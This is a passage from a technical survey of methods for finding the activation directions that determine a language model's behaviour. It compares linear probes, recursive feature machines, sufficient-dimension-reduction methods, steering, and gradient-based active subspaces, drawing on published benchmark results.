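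Xu and Yu (2025), in *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, drop the first stage and train a single network with a k-dimensional first layer to minimise squared error. They prove that the first layer of the best-fitting network converges to the central mean subspace as the sample grows. They assume that the true function is bounded and suitably continuous, that extreme values of Y are rare, that k is known, and that any wrong subspace leaves some of the mean unexplained. The theorem applies to the network with the lowest possible training error, which gradient descent may not find.

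In simulations with up to 30 coordinates, their network did especially well on a function with a jump and three relevant directions. With 1,000 samples, its average error was 0.075, compared with 0.924 for MAVE and 1.652 for SIR. An error of 0 again means an exact estimate, but the maximum here is about 2.4. The network did worse than SAVE on a noisy logarithmic function, where its error was 1.197 and SAVE's was 0.367.

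When k is unknown, Xu and Yu choose it by prediction error. On temperature records from Seoul, this kept about 20 of the 21 possible dimensions on average. They also propose a loss for estimating the whole central subspace, but have no theory for it.

### Why the search fails in 4,096 dimensions

MAVE, KDR, CVE, maximally informative dimensions and narrow networks all search for a projection that explains Y well in the sample. If there are no more activations than dimensions, and the activations are linearly independent, some direction w satisfies $w^\top X_i = Y_i$ for every activation, so the search can fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly. Even with 8,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane usually separates two randomly assigned classes. Testing on new activations exposes the overfitting but doesn't identify the right direction.

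The search can remain hard even with more data, because a random starting direction provides almost no information about which way to move. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a squared component of about 1/4096 along each axis. For label C, the fraction of the variance in Y that such a direction explains is proportional to the product of two squared components, and averages about $5 \times 10^{-8}$. Sampling error hides a signal this small unless there are many millions of activations. For label D, the fraction is thousands of times smaller.

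### Recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine (RFM) replaces the search over subspaces with repeated kernel regressions. It starts with a fixed kernel, fits a predictor, computes the predictor's AGOP and uses the result to change the kernel. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use the Laplace kernel

$$K_M(x, z) = e^{-D/L}, \qquad D^2 = (x - z)^\top M\,(x - z)$$

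where D is the distance between the two activations, L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts. For example, if M gives $x_1$ a weight of 100 and $x_2$ a weight of 1, a difference of 0.1 along $x_1$ counts as much as a difference of 1 along $x_2$.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Set M to the identity, so that all directions count equally.
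2. Compute the n × n matrix $K_M(X, X)$ of similarities between the training activations, and solve $\alpha = (K_M(X, X) + \lambda I)^{-1}y$, where y contains the labels and λ is a ridge penalty. The predictor is $\hat f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K_M(x, x_i)$.
3. Replace M with the AGOP of the predictor, $\frac1n \sum_i \nabla \hat f(x_i)\,\nabla \hat f(x_i)^\top$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
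5. Take the leading eigenvectors of the final M.

The gradient in step 3 has an explicit formula. For the Laplace kernel it is

$$\nabla \hat f(x) = -\frac1L \sum_i \alpha_i\,K_M(x, x_i)\,\frac{M(x - x_i)}{\sqrt{(x - x_i)^\top M (x - x_i)}}$$

leaving out the term for x itself when x is a training activation.

If the first fit depends strongly on $x_1$, the first AGOP gives $x_1$ a large weight. In the next round, activations with similar values of $x_1$ count as close even if they differ in other coordinates. The predictor can then average over many more examples, which is how RFM overcomes the lack of neighbours in high dimensions.

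The same process can lose directions permanently. Every term of the gradient contains the factor M, so if M gives a direction zero weight, all later gradients are zero along it. The weight on a direction that the first fit barely uses can shrink toward zero in the same way. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, therefore add a small multiple of the identity, ηI, to each AGOP and rescale the result so that its diagonal entries sum to d.

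### Running RFM on a language model

Beaglehole and colleagues start with prompts labelled 1 if they contain a concept, such as a hallucination or harmful content, and 0 if they don't. They run each prompt through the model and record the last token's activation after every block. They then train an RFM on each layer's activations to predict the label, and keep the top m eigenvectors.

The detector projects each layer's activation onto that layer's eigenvectors and joins the results into one list. With 32 layers and one eigenvector per layer, each prompt becomes 32 numbers. A final predictor, either a linear regression or another RFM, maps these numbers to the label. On every hallucination benchmark tested with Llama-3.1-8B, the best activation-based detector included an RFM. However, the combined detector's success doesn't show that any one layer's directions are sufficient, because other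 layers can supply information missing from that layer.

They report that as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept can be enough. So few prompts limit which directions RFM can find. Every gradient at a training activation is a combination of differences between training activations, even after each update of M, so all the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues lie in a subspace of at most 63 dimensions. In our Gaussian test data, the closest direction in such a subspace would typically be about 83 degrees from $x_1$.

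Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so 64 prompts can cover the relevant directions far better than if activations varied equally in all directions. But the estimate will still miss a relevant direction that hardly varies among the training prompts. The difference of means and ridge-penalised linear probes have the same limitation, since their weights are also combinations of differences between training activations.

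### Finding the subspace before predicting well

Zhu, Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Fazel proved in May 2026 that the AGOP of a kernel regression can recover the right subspace from far fewer samples than accurate prediction requires. Each of the d coordinates of X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Y is a polynomial in a few projections of X plus Gaussian noise:

$$Y = h(Ux) + \text{noise}$$

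The r rows of U are the relevant directions, and both r and the degree of h stay fixed as d grows. The kernel depends only on the inner product of its two inputs.

The proof relies on the fact that kernel regression learns a polynomial from the lowest degree upwards. With 4,096 coordinates there are 4,096 linear terms, about 8.4 million products of two different coordinates and about 11 billion products of three. Learning all terms of degree p takes roughly $d^p$ samples. If the sample size is

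$$n = d^{\,p+\delta}, \qquad 0 < \delta < 1$$

the fitted function is close to the part of the true function with degree at most p, and the higher-degree terms are missing. Zhu and colleagues show that the AGOP of the fit then converges to the AGOP of this low-degree part. If the low-degree part depends on all r relevant directions, the top r eigenvectors converge to the central subspace.

One of their test functions depends on a single projection z:

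$$h(z) = z + \frac{z^4 - 6z^2 + 3}{\sqrt{24}}$$

For Gaussian z, the linear and fourth-degree parts contribute equally to the variance. With $n = d^{1.5}$, or about 262,000 samples for d = 4,096, the regression fits only the linear part and leaves about half of the signal's variance unexplained, but the gradient of the linear part already points in the right direction. Accurate prediction with the original kernel would need on the order of $d^4$ samples, or about $3 \times 10^{14}$. Once the direction is known, fitting a function of one variable to the projected data needs far fewer samples.

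The condition on the low-degree part is essential. Suppose $Y = z_1 + z_2z_3$ plus noise. With $n = d^{1.5}$, the AGOP converges to a matrix whose only nonzero eigenvalue corresponds to $z_1$, so it does not recover $z_2$ and $z_3$. Under the theorem, recovering them takes more than $d^2$ samples. For example, $n = d^{2.5}$ is about a billion samples when $d = 4{,}096$. A product of three projections, like label D, would need more than $d^3$, or about 69 billion.

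The theorem also requires low coherence, meaning that no single coordinate accounts for too much of the relevant subspace. This condition is needed partly because the data are binary. A squared coordinate always equals 1, so a function of $x_2^2$ alone is constant, but the square of a projection spread over many coordinates still varies.

Even when all the conditions hold, the guaranteed convergence is slow. The error bound includes terms of roughly $d^{-\delta/2}$ and $d^{-(1-\delta)/2}$. The best compromise is δ = 0.5, which makes each term about 1/8 for d = 4,096, before multiplying by unknown constants.

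Zhu and colleagues also prove that the first RFM update stretches the relevant directions and leaves the others nearly unchanged. They only conjecture that this helps the second regression learn higher-degree terms. In their simulations with d = 100, five rounds of RFM reduced the prediction error and the angle between the estimated and true subspaces. They repeated the simulations with Gaussian inputs and with directions concentrated on about four coordinates, which the theorem doesn't cover, and concluded that the method probably works under broader conditions than they can prove.

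### How far the theorem is from real activations

Binary vectors with 4,096 coordinates all have length 64, as Llama's activations do after rescaling, but the two have little else in common. The coordinates of real activations are correlated and continuous, and their variances differ widely. The theorem also assumes that labels are a low-degree polynomial plus Gaussian noise, whereas behaviour labels are usually yes or no. It excludes the Laplace kernel that Beaglehole and colleagues use, because that kernel has a sharp peak where its two inputs coincide.

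The 64 prompts are also far fewer than the theorem requires, and would be too few even for one linear direction. RFM may still work in practice because activations vary more in some directions than in others. If they effectively varied in only 50 directions, replacing $d$ with 50 would reduce $d^{2.5}$ from about a billion to about 18,000, but Zhu and colleagues do not prove that this replacement is valid.

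A preference for simple functions also matters when the network has already computed the answer. In the earlier example, the activation contains $x_3$, $x_4$ and a noisy copy of their product, $t = x_3x_4 + \text{noise}$, and the label is the sign of $x_3x_4$. With unlimited data and a lightly smoothed label, kernel regression would recover the true mean, which depends only on $x_3$ and $x_4$ and so has zero gradient along $t$. But on a realistic sample, it can predict the label from $t$ with a nearly linear function, while using $x_3$ and $x_4$ requires learning their product. RFM would therefore probably rank $t$ first, as a linear probe does, and its later rounds would strengthen that choice.

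## How much linear probes miss in language models

A linear probe fails on labels B, C and D by construction, but real behaviours may not resemble these labels. The direct test is to fit a linear and a more flexible method to the same activations and compare the results. No published study seems to have done this with SIR or SAVE on a language model's activations. The most closely related methods are the erasure methods LEACE, which removes differences in means, and MANCE, which also removes differences in covariances. Most of the comparative evidence comes from recursive feature machines (RFMs), the kernel method that reweights its inputs by the average gradient outer product.

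### Recursive feature machines against linear probes

Beaglehole and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. It appeared in *Science* in February 2026, according to MIT News. Their preprint gives results for the open models Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B.

Each detector had to recognise a property of a text from the model's activations. HaluEval pairs questions with correct or invented answers, and Beaglehole and colleagues trained detectors on 3,997 of these examples. To test transfer, they applied the same detectors to HaluEval's "general" set, which contains responses to other kinds of query. They used 7,000 training examples from FAVA, another hallucination dataset, but only 100 for each test. AgentHarm contains harmful requests to AI agents, and TruthGen contains truthful and dishonest answers, 2,000 of which they used for training.

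On HaluEval with Llama-3.1-8B, detectors that combined all layers reached 93.8% accuracy with RFM, 93.5% with logistic regression and 92.9% with linear regression. Each test set had about 2,000 examples, so RFM classified about six more correctly than logistic regression.

Two things differ between a simple probe and the full RFM detector: RFM is nonlinear, and the detector combines layers. The preprint's other results make it possible to separate them (accuracy in percent):

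| Test | Model | Linear regression, best layer | RFM, best layer | Linear regression, all layers | One RFM direction per layer, combined linearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Gemma-2-9B | 89.1 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| HaluEval general | Gemma-2-9B | 79.1 | 83.0 | 83.4 | 85.0 |
| FAVA | Gemma-2-9B | 54.3 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 62.6 |
| AgentHarm | Llama-3.3-70B | 68.2 | 85.2 | 83.0 | 84.1 |
| TruthGen | Llama-3.3-70B | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 90.6 |

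On the transfer test, switching from linear regression to RFM within one layer gained 3.9 percentage points. Combining linear probes from all layers gained 4.3 points, and doing both gained 5.9. The two improvements therefore overlap, and linear probes on several layers can recover much of what RFM extracts from one.

The gap is largest on AgentHarm with the 70B model, at 17 points within a single layer. But logistic regression, which is also linear, reached 77.0% there, so about half of the gap comes from how linear regression fits its weights. Combining linear probes across layers reached 83.0%, closing most of the rest.

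The detector in the last column of the table computes one score per layer and takes a weighted sum of the scores, so it is a linear function of the activations. Its results are therefore not evidence of nonlinear information. Where it beats ordinary linear probes, RFM has found better weights for a linear detector, and a linear probe with enough data and the right penalty could in principle find the same ones.

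Making the combination step nonlinear usually didn't help. On AgentHarm, TruthGen and ToxicChat, a dataset of user messages, Beaglehole and colleagues fed the layers' linear scores into an RFM instead of a linear regression. This lowered the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, in seven of nine comparisons. On ToxicChat, RFM also scored lower than linear regression within a single layer for all three models. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, RFM scored 0.57 and linear regression scored 0.65.

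Detectors that used RFM at both steps had mixed results. On FAVA with Gemma, this version was the most accurate combined detector, at 66.4%, although accuracy varied by about four points between test sets. On AgentHarm with Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 73.3%, while the fully linear version reached 80.1%.

The comparison also favours RFM in some respects. Beaglehole and colleagues tuned the kernel width and penalty for RFM and the penalty for linear regression, but used the software's default settings for logistic regression. On FAVA, the best single-layer logistic probe had an F1 of 0.05, so it caught almost no hallucinations. A badly placed threshold could cause this even if the probe's direction were good. On most tests, the nonlinear RFM detectors could also use two or three directions per layer, while a linear probe has one.

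All these differences are small compared with the benefit of reading activations at all. When Beaglehole and colleagues asked Gemma and GPT-4o directly whether HaluEval's answers were factual, Gemma was right 52.7% of the time and GPT-4o 65.2%. A linear probe on a single layer of Gemma reached 89.1%.

So on these benchmarks, linearity itself usually lowers accuracy by a few points at most. A study of correctness across 11 models likewise found no gain from nonlinear classifiers. However, a probe can match the best possible accuracy and still miss relevant directions, as in the earlier example, where that accuracy was 87.5%. Comparing cross-entropy could reveal this, but Beaglehole and colleagues report only accuracy and F1.

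### Differences in variance

Methods based on class means miss any direction along which only the variance changes, as with label B. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) analyses what such directions could add. Its method, HiDRA, is for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. The usual way to steer is to add the difference between the class means to each activation.

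HiDRA first multiplies the activation by a random matrix A, which turns it into a longer list of numbers. It then passes each number t through the function

$$\sigma_s(t) = \frac{1+s}{2}\,t + \frac{1-s}{2}\,|t|, \qquad 0 < s < 1$$

and computes the difference of means between the transformed classes. The part with t carries the ordinary mean difference. The part with |t| can differ between the classes even if their means are equal. Under label B, for instance, the average of $x_2$ is zero in both classes, but the average of $|x_2|$ is 1.27 in the positive class and 0.32 in the negative one.

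To estimate how much this second part contributes, Pham and colleagues model an activation as a sum of many overlapping features plus noise. Within each class, every feature is Gaussian and independent of the others. Let r be the ordinary difference of means, and let Δ be the sum, over all features, of the variance in one class minus the variance in the other. They prove that the extra part of the mean difference, $v_{\text{res}}$, satisfies

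$$\lVert v_{\text{res}} \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(1-s)^2}{4}\left(\frac{\kappa^2\Delta^2}{2} - \lVert r \rVert^2\right)$$

where κ is a constant. The guarantee therefore has force only if the variance gap is large compared with the shift in the mean. If the means differ a lot, the right-hand side is negative and the inequality says nothing.

Gaps of opposite sign can also cancel in the sum Δ, which SAVE avoids by squaring them. Under label C, the sign of $x_3x_4$, the variance along the diagonal $x_3 + x_4$ is 1.64 in the positive class and 0.36 in the negative class, and the two values are swapped along the other diagonal. The gaps add up to zero, so the bound is uninformative, although the transformed means differ.

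For label D, the sign of $x_5x_6x_7$, the transformed means of the two classes are exactly equal, because reversing the sign of every coordinate swaps the classes but leaves each |t| unchanged. Adding more random features doesn't help. Like SAVE, HiDRA can use differences in variance and covariance but misses this three-way pattern.

The signal can also be very weak when it lies in only a few of many directions. In the 4,096-dimensional test data, $x_2$ accounts for about 1/4096 of the variance of a random projection. Under label B, the average of |t| therefore differs between the classes by only about 0.02%.

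Pham and colleagues report that HiDRA steers better than existing methods on tests of truthfulness and multiple-choice questions. This fits the theory but doesn't establish how much information real activations carry in their variances, because the improvement could come entirely from how HiDRA intervenes. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, whereas HiDRA's transformation is nonlinear, so the change it makes depends on the activation. Fitting a quadratic probe to the same activations would measure the extra information directly.

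### Features that need more than one direction

A behaviour can also depend on several directions because the model uses more than one to store a single concept. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for such concepts without choosing them in advance.

They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude, if independent, would form a reducible feature, because a model could store each on its own line. A circle is irreducible because knowing the horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one to two values.

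Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions into clusters, reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time, and measured how irreducible each cloud of points was. Among 1,000 clusters from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, those for the days of the week, the years of the twentieth century and the months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, and all three formed circles.

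They then tested whether larger models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31. GPT-2 answered 8, about as many as by guessing, although it also has the circle.

For the larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the five leading principal components of the activation to a position on the circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire activation. So for this task, the plane contains nearly everything about the starting day that the model needs.

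The map from activation to circle is itself a linear probe with two outputs, so a linear probe can recover the whole plane if the researcher knows to predict both coordinates. A yes/no probe can't recover the whole plane. If the activation contained only this plane, a yes/no probe could tell Monday from the other six days, because a straight line can cut off one corner of a heptagon, but it couldn't separate Monday and Thursday from the rest. There are 63 ways to divide the week into two groups, and a straight line can make only the 21 in which each group is a run of consecutive days.

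In practice, linear probes may miss less than this, because activations contain more than the circle. If the points for the seven days spread over six or more dimensions, they can be in general position, and a linear probe can then separate any group of days from the others.

It is also unclear how common multi-dimensional features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and couldn't tell whether this was because most such features have more than two dimensions, because their clustering missed them, or because there aren't many.

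### Truth directions that don't transfer

Poulis and colleagues' truth probes failed on negated statements in early layers but recovered in the middle layers. The probes' failures on harder statements persisted. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

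One task was to check a count over two cities, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", and another was to check a count over five. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the two-city statements scored only 0.57 on the five-city ones. Poulis and colleagues suggest that a model can take a shortcut on the two-city task by checking two separate facts without counting. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations also did poorly on arithmetic with three, with an AUROC below 0.65.

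Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also made the probe's direction almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. Such questions helped some probes transfer better. A probe trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred weakly to simple factual statements without a question, but scored 0.96 on average when both the arithmetic and the factual statements came with one.

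These failures may be due to the probes' training data rather than their linearity. Whether a subspace is sufficient depends on the distribution of activations and labels, so a direction can be sufficient for two-city statements but useless for five-city ones. A nonlinear probe trained on two-city statements might fail in the same way. A linear probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so most of the improvement over 0.57 needed only different training data.

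The gap between 0.82 and 1 may remain because the model hasn't computed the count, or because it encodes the answer nonlinearly or at token positions other than the last. Poulis and colleagues say they can't rule out nonlinear encoding, and they didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers. The probe may also have had too little training data, since it learned 4,096 weights from 1,400 statements.

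Further training can move a direction even when the task stays the same. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on mathematical problems and factual questions, before and after reinforcement learning. The difference of means between the two groups and the linear probe's direction both turned by about 63 degrees. Newly fitted probes separated the groups perfectly both before and after the training. Anyone who reuses a probe after further training therefore needs to check it again.

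Nabi also reports that one direction performed as well as a "full" linear probe with 1,024 weights. But a linear probe also reduces each activation to a score along one direction, so this result is not evidence that one direction is sufficient. The task was also easy, because a classifier using only the prompt's word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.99.

### Why linear probes work so often

Language models perform many nonlinear steps, so linear probes could have failed far more often than they have. One architectural reason for their success is that any feature read out by a linear map must lie in a fixed subspace. This constraint applies to the output step and to the path by which attention copies information between token positions.

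Saurez and colleagues, who made this argument, also make a prediction that is testable without training a probe. The activation for the word "France" should point in the direction the model uses for France in general, including in phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B, they compared such words with indirect descriptions, separately for each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention). Words for countries were closer to descriptions of the same country than to descriptions of other countries in 91.5% of heads, and the figure for cartoon characters was 86.0%. Because these are comparisons of averages, they show that the direction carries information about the concept, but not that it carries all of it.

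The argument doesn't cover the feed-forward blocks, which apply a nonlinear function to many weighted sums of the activation. Such a block can use information that no linear probe can read. For label C, the quantity

$$|x_3 + x_4| - |x_3 - x_4|$$

always has the same sign as $x_3x_4$. A feed-forward block can compute it with four neurons of the simplest kind, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, because |t| is the sum of such a neuron's outputs for t and −t. Before the block, a linear probe for label C does no better than guessing. After the block has written this quantity into the activation, a linear probe can be perfect.

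*The Weight Gram Matrix Captures Sequential Feature Linearization* (2026) argues from an analysis of training that deep networks learn to transform their activations step by step until the target is a linear function of them. This helps explain why probes often succeed at some layers and fail at others. If the paper is right, researchers who report the best layer will tend to find one where a linear probe works, even if the model first represented the information nonlinearly.

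Other explanations start from the training objective. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified model of language in which hidden yes/no concepts generate the text. They proved that, in this model, next-token prediction with cross-entropy and gradient descent's bias towards certain solutions together promote linear representations of concepts. They confirmed some of the predictions on LLaMA-2. Lee and colleagues note that a standard formulation based on next-token prediction applies only to the last activation before the output step. It does not cover the middle layers, where researchers usually place their probes.

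Cross-entropy also creates an incentive to represent particular concepts. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) calculates this for truth in an idealised case. With probability ρ, a text gives the correct answer to a question the model has memorised. Otherwise the text gives one of |A| possible answers at random. A model that knows which kind of text it is reading predicts truthful answers with no loss and the others with a loss of log |A|, so its average loss is

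$$(1-\rho)\log|A|$$

A model that doesn't know has to hedge between the two. As the number of possible answers grows, its extra loss approaches

$$-\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

which is the uncertainty about whether the text is truthful. If half of the texts are truthful, that is one bit for every such answer, and with 100 possible answers it is already 0.96 bits. This gives the model a strong reason to track truth, but the saving is the same whether it stores truth along one direction or in a more complicated way.

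*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (ICML 2026) examines which combinations of features become linearly readable. It assumes that the list of possible feature interactions is fixed and that the representation has too few dimensions to hold them all. The second assumption is realistic, because an activation with 4,096 coordinates has far too few dimensions to give every pairwise product its own direction.

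Under these assumptions, training preferentially keeps interactions that are both common in the data and useful for predicting the next token. When the interactions are orthogonal, each one's priority is the product of its commonness and usefulness. In general, the theory predicts a subspace of whitened interactions rather than a list of named features. The predicted directions became the most linearly readable in synthetic data, in transformers trained for the purpose and in pretrained language models.

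Evidence on factual relations supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study of triplets that link a subject to an object, such as a country to its capital. Linear representations of a relation tended to emerge when the subjects and objects in its triplets often occurred together in the training data, and failed to emerge when they rarely did.

A linear probe is therefore most likely to fail on distinctions that are rare in training text or do little to predict the next word. One plausible example is whether a sentence's count of five cities is correct. Benchmarks built from common questions and familiar kinds of harmful request would then overstate how much linear probes capture about unusual behaviours.

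## Using the model's own gradients

The methods so far treat the link between activation and behaviour as unknown and estimate it from examples. That estimation is unnecessary when the behaviour is a number computed from the model's output, such as a logit difference. For a fixed prompt, let x be the last token's activation at some layer. Earlier tokens can't attend to the last one, so changing x doesn't change their activations. The logit difference is then a function f(x) computed by the remaining layers, whose weights we know.

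Backpropagation computes the gradient of f exactly, apart from rounding. Estimating it by changing one coordinate at a time would take 4,097 runs of those layers. Backpropagation takes at most about four times as much computation as one run, however many coordinates there are, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics*.

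Each gradient also provides 4,096 numbers, compared with one from a labelled example. For $f = x_5x_6x_7$, the numerical score behind label D, the gradients at three random activations almost always span the whole three-dimensional subspace. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for kernel regression would require more than 69 billion labelled examples for a product like this.

### Ridge functions

A ridge function depends on its input only through a few projections:

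$$f(x) = g(A^\top x)$$

where A has fewer columns than x has coordinates. Glaws and colleagues prove that when Y = f(X), the columns of A span a sufficient subspace exactly when f has this form. If Y is independent of X given the projection, and X determines Y, then Y is independent of itself given the projection. That is possible only if the projection already fixes its value. Finding the central subspace therefore amounts to finding the smallest A.

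The function f is defined even for activations that no prompt produces, so an experimenter can draw X from a Gaussian. This guarantees that the central subspace exists and that the linearity and constant-variance conditions hold. But the central subspace can depend on the chosen distribution. In an example from Glaws and colleagues, f equals $(a^\top x)^2$ when all coordinates are positive and $(b^\top x)^2$ otherwise. The central subspace is the line along a if the inputs have only positive coordinates, but the plane spanned by a and b if the inputs are Gaussian. Gaussian activations could likewise trigger computations that real prompts never trigger.

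Glaws and colleagues studied SIR and SAVE for this problem because both methods need only the values of f. Their theorem for SAVE assumes only that the input density is elliptically symmetric, and this condition is too weak. The earlier example of a Gaussian vector times a random multiplier satisfies it, but SAVE gave the irrelevant directions nonzero eigenvalues.

Their main warning is that important directions can look unimportant. For $f = x_1x_2$ with Gaussian inputs, the SIR matrix is zero, for the same reason as with label C. Shifting the function to $(x_1 + c_1)(x_2 + c_2)$ breaks the symmetry, and SIR then finds both directions if the constants are nonzero and differ in absolute value. If $c_1 = c_2 \neq 0$, it finds only the diagonal $x_1 + x_2$, because swapping the two inputs leaves the function unchanged.

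SAVE fails on a "bullseye" function f, which takes one value in the ring between radius 1 and radius 1.87 and another value everywhere else. If the two inputs are standard Gaussian, they have mean zero and identity covariance given either value of f, so SIR and SAVE both return a zero matrix. Someone who trusted the eigenvalues would discard both inputs, even though f depends on both.

With finite samples, estimated eigenvalues are never exactly zero, even for a perfect ridge function, so a small real effect can look like sampling noise. Glaws and colleagues show that the error in the estimated subspace shrinks with the square root of the number of samples in the smallest slice, and is larger when the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped is small. They suggest bootstrapping (recomputing the eigenvalues on resampled data) or cross-validation to distinguish real effects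 from noise.

### The active subspace

Gradients avoid the cancellation that defeats SIR and SAVE. The slope of f along a unit vector w is $w^\top\nabla f$, and its average square is

$$E\big[(w^\top \nabla f(X))^2\big] = w^\top M w, \qquad M = E\big[\nabla f(X)\,\nabla f(X)^\top\big]$$

M is again the average gradient outer product (AGOP), but it is computed from the network itself instead of a fitted predictor. If f is smooth and X has a positive density on a convex region, the eigenvectors of M with nonzero eigenvalues span exactly the central subspace. M is the identity for $x_1x_2$ and a multiple of the identity for a slightly smoothed bullseye.

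Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *asKAN*, define the leading direction as the w that maximises this average square. Computational scientists call the span of the first k eigenvectors the active subspace. The analyst chooses k, so an active subspace can leave out directions that have a small effect but that the central subspace must include.

Take the following function of a standard Gaussian X:

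$$f(x) = 2x_1 + 0.5\,x_3x_4$$

The gradient is 2 along $x_1$, $0.5x_4$ along $x_3$, $0.5x_3$ along $x_4$ and zero along everything else. The cross terms average to zero, so M is diagonal, with entries 4, 0.25 and 0.25 for $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$. The central subspace has three dimensions, and the active subspace with k = 1 is the line along $x_1$.

### What dropping directions costs

The Poincaré inequality limits how much a function can vary if its slopes are small. For a standard Gaussian, the variance of a function is at most its average squared gradient. Now fix the projection onto the k directions we keep. The dropped coordinates are still standard Gaussian, so the inequality applies to them. Averaging over the projection gives

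$$E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X) \mid V^\top X)\big] \le \lambda_{k+1} + \dots + \lambda_d$$

where the columns of V are the leading k eigenvectors and the λs are the eigenvalues of M in decreasing order. The left-hand side is the variance of f that the kept directions can't explain. *A unified performance analysis of likelihood-informed subspace methods* (2021) uses the same argument for other distributions, with a constant in front of the gradient term.

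The total variance of the example is 4.25, of which $2x_1$ contributes 4 and $0.5x_3x_4$ contributes 0.25.

| Directions kept | Most that can be lost | Variance lost |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $x_1$, $x_3$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $x_1$, $x_3$, $x_4$ | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only $x_1$ thus loses about 6% of the variance. The bound is twice the true loss because the product has a slope along each of its two factors and the bound counts both. Adding $x_3$ halves the bound but recovers none of the lost variance, because knowing $x_3$ without $x_4$ doesn't change the product's expected value.

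The bound can also be very loose. For $f = x_1 + 0.1\sin(20x_2)$, the average squared slope is 1 along $x_1$ and 2 along $x_2$, so $x_2$ ranks first, even though its rapid oscillation contributes only 0.005 of the total variance of 1.005. *A function approximation algorithm using multilevel active subspaces* (2025) explains that the leading eigenvectors minimise the upper bound on the error, not the error itself.

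*A probabilistic framework for approximating functions in active subspaces* (2018) states the bound as a constant times the sum of the dropped eigenvalues, and this constant matters outside the Gaussian case. *Generalized bounds for active subspaces* (Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth, 2019) covers distributions with no finite constant and proves bounds that shrink more slowly as the eigenvalues fall. Separated clusters, like the two squares earlier, are the worst case, because f can differ between them while every gradient is zero.

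The bound with constant 1 also assumes whitened activations. For Gaussian activations with covariance Σ, the bound uses $\Sigma^{1/2}\nabla f$ instead of the raw gradient, because a direction in which activations barely differ adds little variance to $f$, even if the slope is steep.

### Jacobians of language models

A language model outputs a score for every token, so it has a gradient for each one. The Jacobian J collects them in a matrix, with one row per token. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, combine these rows by asking how far a small change δ to the activation moves the predicted distribution p. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same:

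$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

G is also the sum, over all tokens, of the outer product of the gradient of the token's log-probability with itself, weighted by the token's probability. It therefore extends $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$ from a single number $f$ to the whole distribution over tokens at one activation.

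Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 coordinates. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, forming J would have taken thousands of Jacobian products at every step, so they approximated G's effect with a few hundred partial runs of the model per case.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured G in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To test it, they moved activations in 64 random directions by 14 amounts, and the KL divergence that G predicted closely matched the observed divergence. They summarised the eigenvalues with the participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda)^2/\sum\lambda^2$, which equals m if m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. The median ratio was 23.3 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 24.8 for Gemma-2-9B, 30.1 for Mistral-7B and 47.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, or about 1% of the available dimensions. The ratio was lowest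 in early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose to between 37 and 97 in late ones.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) found a related pattern in the opposite part of the network. For a fixed input, the effective dimension of the map from the input to a given layer fell steadily with the layer's depth. Both results suggest that fewer directions dominate the effect of one point in the network on another when more layers separate them.

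These figures don't show that 20 to 50 directions are sufficient. In the worked example, f depends on three directions, but the participation ratio is only 1.26. Shafran and Geva also compute G separately for each context, and the sensitive directions vary between contexts. When the outcome is a single number, its gradient at any one activation spans just one direction, even if the function depends on hundreds. Finding the full subspace requires averaging over many activations.

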